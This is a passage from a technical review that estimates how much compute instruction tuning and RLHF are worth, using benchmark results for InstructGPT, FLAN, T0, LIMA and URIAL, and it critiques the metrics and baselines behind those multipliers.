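|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| SFT | 0.198 | 0.235 | 0.225 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.231 | 0.227 |
| PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.220 |

The smallest InstructGPT beats the largest GPT-3, 0.214 to 0.196. But GPT-3's score did not rise from 6B to 175B, a 29-fold increase in compute, so any InstructGPT score above 0.197 would have produced the same "above 130". A fitted estimate is also unreliable, because it depends on which base models set the slope. The slope between the two smaller models gives a CEG of 26, the slope between the smallest and the largest gives about 74,000, and the slope between the two larger ones gives no finite value.

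None of the tuned models improves on ROUGE-L between 6B and 175B either, which suggests that the metric cannot detect whatever a larger model does better. When explaining why they used human judges, Stiennon and colleagues had already noted that other researchers criticized ROUGE for correlating poorly with human judgments of summaries. The gain from tuning may well be real, but the scores don't support converting it into compute.

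The table above serves for both benchmarks because the paper's CNN/DM and TLDR rows are identical to three decimal places in all 12 entries. Two different sets of documents would not produce that by chance, so somebody probably pasted one row over the other. The same appendix describes the few-shot versions of both summarization tests as containing "French / English pairs", a phrase that belongs to the translation test, so text was copied between entries there. The preprint by Ouyang and colleagues has only one version in its submission history, dated 4 March 2022, with no correction. Until a correction appears, the two summarization results count as one, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which dataset it belongs to.

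TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues used three prompts: one with six question-and-answer pairs, one with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and one with both. Specially trained language models then judged whether each answer was true, and whether it was both true and informative. (A model that always declines to comment is truthful but useless.)

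| Judged on | Prompt | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | Question-and-answer pairs | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% | 28.5% |
| True and informative | Instruction | 21.2% | 21.2% | 22.6% | 33.9% |
| True and informative | Both | 21.8% | 26.7% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| True | Question-and-answer pairs | 31.2% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| True | Instruction | 34.0% | 41.4% | 57.0% | 35.5% |
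| True | Both | 33.5% | 34.8% | 43.8% | 32.2% |

The small InstructGPT beats the 175B GPT-3 in three of the six rows. In the third row the two tie, and the 6B GPT-3 beats both. In the fourth row the small InstructGPT beats the 175B model but scores below the untuned model of its own size, so tuning made it slightly worse. The usual rule for lower bounds would still give a CEG "above 130" there, but the rule is valid only when the base curve rises, and in that row it falls. In the fifth row, where the curve clearly rises, the CEG is 1.4.

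Part of the flatness may come from how the benchmark's designers chose the questions. They selected some because GPT-3 gets them wrong, which would hold down the baseline model's score. Ouyang and colleagues report that removing these questions reduces the gain from PPO by only a couple of percentage points. They do not publish the base scores by size for the remaining questions, so the effect on the slope is unknown.

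Human raters disagreed with the automatic scores. When Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the answers, most of their PPO models showed "small but significant" improvements over GPT-3, but the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, on which the bound is based, did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. In their acknowledgements, they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's designers, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains. They nonetheless wrote in the preprint that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

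TruthfulQA is also the basis for another high bound in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a CEG above 220 for WebGPT, a GPT-3 tuned to look things up with a web browser. They computed it the same way, by comparing a small tuned model's improvement with the improvement from moving to 175B. A browser may help a great deal with such questions, but TruthfulQA scores change so little with model size that they are a poor way to measure how much compute that help is worth.

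None of the three benchmarks is good evidence for a multiplier of 130. Before computing a multiplier, researchers should plot the untuned scores against compute and check that they rise by several times their sampling error over the range being used. If they don't, researchers should report the gain in points and note that it has no compute equivalent.

### The alignment tax

The multipliers below 1 are the "alignment tax" that PPO-ptx was meant to reduce. Without the pretraining text, the losses are far larger. This table gives the few-shot results at 175B:

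| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | CEG of PPO | CEG of PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 | below 0.0074 | 4.5 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | below 0.0074 | 1.1 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 0.016 | 0.29 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | below 0.0074 | 0.09 |

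On three of the five benchmarks, the 175B PPO model scores below the smallest GPT-3, yet labelers liked its responses about as much as those of PPO-ptx. Two models with nearly equal preference scores can therefore have multipliers that differ by a factor of 100 or more on a benchmark.

The cause lies in what the PPO objective covers. For each customer prompt x and the model's response y, PPO maximizes

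r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being tuned gives to the response, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to it. The second term is the penalty for diverging from the SFT model, known as the KL penalty after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. OpenAI set β to 0.02. Both terms depend only on responses to customers' prompts. Nothing in the objective protects an ability that those prompts seldom call for, such as translating from French, and changes to the parameters that raise the reward can damage it as a side effect.

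PPO-ptx adds a third term,

γ × log π(z),

where z is a text from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the model also has to stay good at predicting ordinary web text. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response in the reinforcement learning. Web text contains translations, news reports, tables and much else, so this term defends a wide range of abilities at once. On the 1.3B model, any γ of at least 20 reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, the two benchmarks the researchers used for this check. The reward fell somewhat as γ rose, but labelers' ratings hardly changed.

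The additional pretraining in PPO-ptx seems too small to explain, on its own, a CEG of 2 on HellaSwag. Tuning ran for 256,000 responses, which implies about two million pretraining examples. Even if each example filled the model's 2,048-token context, they would total 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the tokens used to pretrain GPT-3.

A simpler remedy would have been to increase β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. The researchers tried this on the 1.3B model, raising β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. Labelers also gave poor ratings to a model trained with β at 2. The result was similar when the penalty measured divergence from plain GPT-3 instead of the SFT model, so the SFT model's own losses on some benchmarks probably weren't the cause. More likely, raising β didn't fix the problem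 because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, and so doesn't directly limit how the model changes on other tasks.

PPO-ptx did not remove the tax entirely. Ouyang and colleagues say it still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. The size of the remaining loss also depends on when training stops. In a longer run of the 1.3B model, with 512,000 responses instead of 256,000, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. A benchmark multiplier for "RLHF" therefore depends on settings such as γ and the length of training, which would barely affect the result of a preference test.

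Some scores could have been biased upwards because the reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned on several public datasets, including DROP and QuAC. Ouyang and colleagues say they used this starting point for historical reasons and that others gave similar results. The effect on DROP can't have been large, because InstructGPT did so badly on it.

### A test from outside OpenAI

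All these scores come from InstructGPT's developers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) ran a small test on GPT-3 and InstructGPT at four sizes. They gave each model a sentence with up to ten offensive words and told it to remove up to three specific ones. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the models it offered to outside users, so the sizes here are estimates.

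| Estimated size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 1.0% ± 0.3 | 1.6% ± 0.3 | 4 |
| 1.3B | 1.1% ± 0.3 | 2.5% ± 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 6.7B | 8.7% ± 0.8 | 5.4% ± 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 175B | 38.5% ± 1.3 | 35.6% ± 1.3 | 0.7 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, and the CEGs are interpolated as before. The differences at 1.3B and 6.7B are about three standard errors, so they are probably real, while those at the smallest and largest sizes could be due to chance. The CEG of 4 also comes from the flat bottom of the base curve, where almost four times the compute improved GPT-3's score by a tenth of a point.

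This result is harder to dismiss than a low translation score because the task is to follow an explicit instruction, which OpenAI tuned InstructGPT to do. If the multiplier of 130 applied here, the 1.3B InstructGPT would do at least as well as the 175B GPT-3, but it gets only 2.5% right, while GPT-3 gets 38.5%. Removing exactly the right words and changing nothing else seems to depend much more on model size than on tuning, though a single synthetic task can't establish how general that is.

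Scheurer and colleagues also had people compare the two 175B models' summaries of 100 Reddit posts with summaries by the posts' own writers. InstructGPT's summaries won 35% of the comparisons and GPT-3's won 19%, a difference of roughly 144 rating points. So at 175B, the paper found a clear gain from tuning when people judged the text but none when a program checked for an exact match.

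## Tuning on public task collections: FLAN, T0 and their successors

OpenAI paid people to write InstructGPT's training data, and the tuned model gained little on public benchmarks. A few months earlier, Google and an open research collaboration had each built tuning data from public benchmarks instead. Their tuned models, FLAN and T0, beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks held out of tuning. The best-known claim from this work is that T0 outperforms models 16 times its size, but that compares two different model families, which makes it hard to tell how much tuning alone contributed.

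### Turning datasets into instructions

A public dataset for a language task is usually a table. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, each row holds a premise, a hypothesis and a label. A template turns each row into an instruction and an answer, for example by inserting the two statements into "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and replacing the label with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The model then trains on this text as in any supervised tuning.

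In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) converted 62 datasets this way and wrote ten templates for each. Up to three templates reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging whether one was positive. For classification tasks, they added a list of the permitted answers to the prompt. They tuned LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter Google model that had only been pretrained, and called the result FLAN.

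Sanh, Webson and colleagues introduced T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), as part of BigScience, a year-long project with 600 researchers. They asked the research community for prompts and encouraged contributors to vary their style. In one prompt, a Quora administrator asks whether to merge two questions. By the time of the paper, 36 people had written 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. T0 itself was trained on 39 datasets, with about eight prompts each, starting from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an earlier Google model.

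### Holding out types of task

Doing well on a task seen in training is weak evidence that a model can follow instructions in general. Both groups therefore removed whole types of task from the tuning data and tested on those. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters and tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out, so the scores reported for FLAN come from several models. Sanh and colleagues trained one main model, T0, and held out four types of task: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, sentence completion, and telling apart the senses of a word. They also excluded every dataset that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3 from T0's training.

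The same project trained two further models on more datasets. T0+ added GPT-3's evaluation datasets to the training data, and T0++ added most of another benchmark collection, SuperGLUE. On HellaSwag, T0's median score over all prompts was 33.7%. T0+, which had trained on HellaSwag, scored 85.8%, higher than the 175B GPT-3. Using that score to calculate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would measure the effect of training on HellaSwag itself.

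The boundaries between task types are partly a matter of judgment. When Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on inference, they also removed the paraphrase datasets from its training, because recognizing a paraphrase resembles recognizing that one sentence follows from another. Sanh and colleagues kept paraphrase data in T0's training. They argue that inference works in one direction and paraphrase in both, and they cite earlier work in which training on paraphrases lowered scores on RTE, an inference benchmark. T0's gains on inference, which are among its largest, therefore come from a somewhat looser test than FLAN's.

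### FLAN against GPT-3 and against its own base model

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used the FLAN template that scored best on each dataset's separate development data, where such data existed. The choice of template can matter a lot. On CB, an inference test with 56 questions, FLAN scored 83.9% with the chosen template but averaged 64.1% over all its templates, while few-shot GPT-3 scored 82.1%.

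FLAN and GPT-3 also differ in pretraining data and compute. LaMDA-PT has fewer parameters than GPT-3 but seems to have used more training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.54 × 10²³ operations for the 137B LaMDA model and 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3. LaMDA's figure is higher because it trained on more than twice as many tokens. Even if the two families were otherwise equivalent, a win over GPT-3 would give a lower bound of only 3.14/5.54 ≈ 0.57, which is below 1 and so is not evidence of a gain from tuning.

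Comparing FLAN with untuned LaMDA-PT isolates the effect of instruction tuning. Scores are published for both models and GPT-3, so FLAN's lead over GPT-3 can be split into the gain from tuning and the difference between LaMDA-PT and GPT-3. The scores below are zero-shot, and FLAN's are averaged over its templates.

| Dataset | GPT-3 | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | FLAN's lead over GPT-3 | Due to the base model | Due to tuning |
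|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 63.5 | 73.3 | 78.3 | +14.8 | +9.8 | +5.0 |
| ANLI R2 (inference) | 35.4 | 39.9 | 43.9 | +8.5 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 83.2 | 79.5 | 92.2 | +9.0 | −3.7 | +12.7 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 57.6 | 41.8 | 77.4 | +19.8 | −15.8 | +35.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 21.9 | 66.5 | +2.2 | −42.4 | +44.6 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 70.2 | 68.3 | 67.3 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

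FLAN's lead over GPT-3 doesn't reliably show how much tuning helped. On RTE, LaMDA-PT had two thirds of that lead before tuning. On TriviaQA, FLAN barely beats GPT-3, although tuning tripled LaMDA-PT's score. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, Wei and colleagues report a large margin over GPT-3, but LaMDA-PT scored 81.0% before tuning and 80.2% after, so none of that margin came from tuning.

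Tuning also did little where the task already looks like pretraining. On seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, most of which amount to finishing a sentence, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. On HellaSwag, one of the seven, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. At GPT-3's slope of 7.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is a CEG of 0.83, which is within sampling error of 1.

### With solved examples in the prompt

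LaMDA-PT's zero-shot score on TriviaQA was only a third of GPT-3's. It is unlikely to have known that much less, and the few-shot results suggest another explanation for the gap. The table's translation scores are mean BLEU scores for translating both to and from English, with French, German and Romanian as the other languages.

| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot | Gain, zero-shot | Gain, few-shot |
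|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (another version) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 36.6 | 2.1 |
| SST (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 41.6 | 2.1 |
| Translation | 10.0 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 11.1 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 40.8 | 29.8 | 5.9 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 17.2 | 11.5 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 12.7 | 9.6 |

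In the first three rows, a handful of solved examples improved the untuned model almost exactly as much as tuning did. Most of the zero-shot gain there comes from learning what kind of answer the test requires. In the last two rows, most of the gain remains when both models are given examples.

Because the gain is in the exponent of the CEG, the difference between formats is enormous once somebody converts it to compute. Suppose that ten times the compute would raise LaMDA-PT's TriviaQA score by 10 points in either format. Tuning would then have a CEG of about 4,600 zero-shot and 1.6 few-shot. (The slope is invented. Wei and colleagues tested five sizes of model, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, but published the averages for each size only as a chart.)

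A slope read off that chart should be measured against each model's compute, not its size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts the 69B LaMDA model at 1.20 × 10²³ operations, so going from 69B to 137B doubles the parameters but multiplies compute by 4.6. Between those two models, the slope per tenfold increase in parameters would be more than twice as steep as the slope per tenfold increase in compute.

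Wei and colleagues gave the baseline, LaMDA-PT, prompts that OpenAI had optimized for GPT-3, without adapting them. They also gave it at most ten examples, while FLAN got up to 16. Both choices probably inflate the gain from tuning.

Another of their experiments, however, suggests that on eight SuperGLUE tasks, instruction tuning did more than explain the answer format. It used prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a few input vectors, here ten, to put in front of each question. This gives the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, close to the best prompt that the training examples can provide. Even with this help, LaMDA-PT scored below FLAN, whose instruction tuning had again excluded tasks of the tested type. LaMDA-PT averaged 63.8 when the vectors were trained on 32 examples and 79.2 when they were trained on the full dataset, compared with 78.1 and 87.4 for FLAN.

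### T0 and the sixteenfold claim

T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth as many parameters (11 billion against 175 billion). The difference in training compute is smaller. Brown and colleagues list 3.30 × 10²² operations for the largest T5 and 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in the same table, a ratio of 9.5.

The two ratios differ for two reasons. T5 trained on a trillion tokens where GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, which raises its compute per parameter. T5 also consists of an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, so each token passes through only about half of the parameters. The cost is therefore about 3ND instead of 6ND:

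C ≈ 3 × (11 × 10⁹) × (1,000 × 10⁹) = 3.3 × 10²² operations.

T0 actually started from a T5 that had been pretrained on another 100 billion tokens, which Sanh and colleagues call T5+LM. The extra training lowers the ratio to about 8.7. It was necessary because T5 had learned only to fill gaps in text, not to continue text as GPT-3 does. Where "16 times" is given as an estimate of compute, a better estimate is about 9.

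Even the figure of 9 does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the architecture and the pretraining objective also changed. Sanh and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining a model to fill in gaps in text is much more effective than pretraining it to predict the next word. Their comparison of T0 with T5+LM holds both the architecture and the pretraining objective constant. In this table, GPT-3's figures come from Wei and colleagues, and the others are medians over prompts.

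| Dataset | Guessing | T5+LM 11B | T0 3B | T0 11B | GPT-3 175B, zero-shot | GPT-3 175B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| ANLI R3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| CB | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 82.1 |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| Winogrande | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
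| Mean of all 11 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 62.5 | – | – |

The tuned 3B model beats the untuned 11B model on 8 of the 11 datasets, though by less than a point on three of them. If both T5 sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, the usual rule for lower bounds gives a CEG above 11/3 ≈ 3.7.

That number means very little, because T5+LM's mean score is only 1.5 points above chance, which a model of any size can match. There is also no evidence that the score rises with model size, since Sanh and colleagues report the untuned model at only one size and smaller versions may also score at chance. Tuning produced large gains, 46 points on StoryCloze and 45 on CB, but they have no compute equivalent.

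T5+LM was also an unusually weak baseline for a model of its size. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it got 6.2% right, while a 13B GPT-3 got 72.5%. GPT-3 had an unfair advantage, because its training text probably included more than half of the test passages. Much of T0's tuning may have gone into finishing the conversion from filling gaps to answering prompts, which a GPT-style model would not need. The same tuning data could therefore be worth much less on GPT-3.

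On HellaSwag, a ratio between model families can mislead badly in the other direction. T0's score rises from 33.7% to 57.9% when the prompt omits the instruction. On the line through GPT-3's scores at 1.3B and 6B, the higher score corresponds to a GPT-3 of about 1.9 billion parameters, which would have used a tenth of T5+LM's compute. A cross-family "multiplier" would be 0.09 on this test and above 8 on StoryCloze. Scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because OpenAI adjusted for the length of the answer options and Sanh and colleagues did not.

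Two more details affect comparisons with GPT-3's published scores. First, OpenAI reported results from one prompt per dataset, presumably a good one. When Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts, the one OpenAI had used scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to chance. Comparing T0's median with GPT-3's best prompt understates T0's lead. Second, Wei and colleagues learned from OpenAI that GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for DROP and SQuADv2 contained solved questions about the same passage. FLAN's prompts did not, so its 40.9 on SQuADv2 isn't comparable with GPT-3's 59.5.

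### How the gain depends on the tuning data

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks and also teaches it to follow instructions. To separate these two effects, Wei and colleagues tuned LaMDA-PT on the same data without instructions, using either bare inputs and outputs or inputs preceded only by the names of the task and dataset. The untuned model's averages in the first row are calculated from its scores on the individual datasets.

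| Tuning data | Prompt at test | Inference | Reading | Questions without a passage | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LaMDA-PT) | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Name of task and dataset | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Name of task and dataset | Names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
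| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Practice on dozens of tasks gave no overall gain by itself, and it lowered the score on questions without a passage by ten points. The whole improvement depends on the model's ability to connect a task with its description. This fits the view of tuning as elicitation, because the amount of practice was the same in every tuned row. The 60.2 for inference depends heavily on CB, which has 56 questions.

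The number of different tasks matters too. Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters (inference, commonsense and question answering) and added the remaining seven to the tuning data one at a time. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with every cluster except sentiment analysis and had not levelled off at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one added almost 10% on average, while the number of templates made hardly any difference.

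Sanh and colleagues found the opposite on that last point. The median score, averaged over their 11 datasets, rose from 43.2 without tuning to 57.3 with one prompt per dataset, 60.0 with an average of 5.7 and 62.5 with the full set of eight. The first prompt accounted for almost three quarters of the total gain, though. They suggest that their prompts helped more than FLAN's because they were more varied.

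When the training collection grew from 39 to 49 datasets, the median fell on three of the five remaining held-out datasets, according to the full results in the appendix, although the text of the paper says it rose on all five. On RTE it fell from 81.2% to 65.0%. With 55 datasets the median was higher than with 39 on all five, so the general conclusion holds, but a multiplier calculated from the 49-dataset model would have been quite different.

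A CEG for "instruction tuning" therefore applies to one collection of data on one base model, and later collections improved on these two. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists two successors to T0 that also started from the 11B T5, Tk-Instruct (April 2022) and Flan-T5 (October 2022). *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes a dataset that merges the earlier public collections, adds new templates and mixes several prompt formats. Training on it gave better results than training on the 2021 FLAN data or an extended version of the T0 data, both on task types included in the tuning data and on two broad held-out tests, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and BBH (hard tasks from the BIG-bench collection). The included task types covered chain-of-thought tasks, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

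The new models also beat OPT-IML-Max 175B, a tuned version of Meta's counterpart to GPT-3. Both sides of this comparison are tuned and they come from different families, so it gives no lower bound on the CEG of either one's tuning. But better data produced extra gain, so a multiplier derived from FLAN or T0 is probably too low for later instruction tuning measured on the same kind of test.

The gain from tuning depends at least as much on the type of held-out task as on the collection. T0 scored higher than T5+LM on all 14 BIG-bench tasks tested, but by more than 20 points on three and less than two on four. Whether tuning helps at all also depends on the base model. Tuning on FLAN's data lowered the average score on held-out tasks for LaMDA models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

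### OpenAI's test of the same data

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tuned two copies of 175B GPT-3, one on the FLAN data and one on the T0 data, and had labelers judge both. Each copy trained on about a million examples. For T0, they used the largest training mixture, the one for T0++. They kept the version of each model that their reward model scored highest, which gave both models some help in pleasing labelers.

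On a quality scale from 1 to 7, the FLAN-tuned and T0-tuned models scored above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given a good few-shot prompt. The SFT model scored higher than both, although it was trained on only about 13,000 prompts, roughly an eightieth of the number of examples in the public data. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT won 78% of the time against the FLAN-tuned model and 79% against the T0-tuned one.

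If a tuned model performs as well as the prompted base model, its CEG against that baseline is 1, whatever the slope. The direct comparisons suggest that the FLAN-tuned model's CEG could be lower. InstructGPT led prompted GPT-3 by 156 rating points and the FLAN-tuned model by 220, which puts the FLAN-tuned model 64 points below prompted GPT-3. That is a CEG of 0.14 if a tenfold increase in compute is worth 74 points, or 0.37 if it is worth 147. However, the margins of error on the two win rates overlap, and subtracting ratings was unreliable for these models, so 1 remains a reasonable estimate. Against plain GPT-3, the CEG is above 1.

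Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the kinds of task in the public datasets. Researchers build these datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but such tasks made up only 18% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Ouyang and colleagues add that public datasets rarely match the variety of real users' requests.

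The explanation is plausible, but the experiment favored OpenAI's own data because InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source and on the same labelers' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to this particular group of people, not to users in general. By the standard used in the FLAN and T0 papers, the test was held out for the models tuned on public data but not for InstructGPT, although the individual customers were new.

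This bias affects the 78% and 79% figures more than the tie with prompted GPT-3. The prompted model wasn't trained on OpenAI's customer data either, and the reward model helped select both its prompt and the tuned models' final versions. The tie is therefore the fairer measure of what a million public examples were worth to these labelers. It was measured on GPT-3, and the benchmark gains on LaMDA-PT and T5, so the difference in base models may explain some of the contrast. Ouyang and colleagues still expect that the most broadly capable instruction-following model would train on both public and customer data.

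## Choosing a fair untuned baseline: prompts, examples and test format

The FLAN-tuned copy of GPT-3 had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 1 relative to plain GPT-3, but only about 1 relative to GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. Calling a model "untuned" describes its parameters but not the effort made to get good answers from it, so a CEG is hard to interpret without a description of that effort.

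### Four ways to test an untuned model

Estimators have four main choices, in rising order of effort:

1. A bare instruction. The model gets the user's request and nothing else, so it may continue the request instead of answering it.
2. A formatted prompt. A template marks where the request ends and where the answer should begin, for instance with headings. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found that this consistently gets an answer.
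3. Few-shot examples. The prompt also contains solved examples, which the estimator may pick at random or write with great care.
4. Light tuning on the test format. The estimator trains the base model and the tuned model on the same extra questions, similar to those in the test, and only then compares them.

The right baseline depends on what the multiplier is for. The bare instruction is fair for the public, who type a request and expect an answer. A company whose engineers write prompts can use the few-shot model without any training, so it should count only what tuning adds to that. Anyone who claims that tuning made a model more capable needs the shared training, because otherwise the tuned model may just be better at giving the kind of answer the test requires. On the SST benchmark, 15 solved examples were enough to eliminate a CEG of 48.

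The baseline also includes the settings that control how a model picks each next token. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, varied these settings for Mistral-7B-v0.2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They used MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks the answers to a question (the first turn) and a follow-up (the second turn) from 1 to 10. With no examples, the base model scored 6.61 on first turns when it always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. Three carefully written examples raised the score only to 7.00. The base model's score depended heavily on how random the choice of tokens was, while the tuned version did about equally well under all settings, so badly chosen settings make the gain from tuning look larger than it is.

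### The case that tuning mostly elicits ability

If a base model can already do nearly everything its tuned version can, a very small amount of tuning should be enough to bring out those abilities. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They tested this by tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens) without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote most of the rest themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

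Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 58% with Google's Bard, in 46% with Anthropic's Claude and in 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57%.

The fifth opponent, Alpaca 65B, is the most informative because it started from the same base model as LIMA. It had trained on 52,000 examples, yet the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. The other four opponents started from different base models, so their results mix the effects of tuning and pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that a thousand well-chosen examples can work as well as many thousands. But Zhou and colleagues didn't report a comparison with the untuned LLaMA, so their results don't give the gain g needed to calculate a multiplier.

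The hypothesis is about knowledge and abilities, but the crowd workers judged which answer they liked. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested whether so little tuning also helps on benchmarks. They tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on two "Instruct" datasets of nearly 60,000 examples each. The Instruct datasets have shorter answers and many benchmark-style questions. They scored the tuned models on 34 benchmarks and had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

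GPT-4 preferred the models tuned on LIMA's data, but those models did worse on the benchmarks. A random 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the Instruct data gave about the same benchmark performance as the full sets and did poorly with GPT-4. Combining 1,000 examples of each kind gave good results on both. A small amount of tuning was therefore enough for either test, provided that it resembled the test. This fits the idea of elicitation, but it also means that the choice of a thousand examples can decide which of two published multipliers looks impressive. (The judged test used LIMA's own prompts, which favored LIMA's data.)

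For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned version the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. On average, the untuned version ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The two models disagreed mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and more often near the start of an answer. Facts mostly appeared at positions where they agreed.

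This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. At every position the base model had the tuned model's own text to continue, including the opening, which shows what sort of document it is. An answer of 200 tokens would still contain about 16 that the base model didn't rank in its top three, and in arithmetic one wrong token can ruin the answer. The agreement shows that the base model can closely predict a tuned model's next token when given the text so far, but not that it would write a similar answer by itself.

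Lin and colleagues therefore also tried to get good answers from base models without tuning them. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general rules for an AI assistant and three fixed examples. Each example answer acknowledges the request, gives a detailed list and ends with a summary. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while the version tuned by its developer averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B with the prompt also did better than Meta's RLHF-tuned version. If these results are taken at face value, the CEG of the developers' tuning is at or below 1.

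### Where prompting falls short

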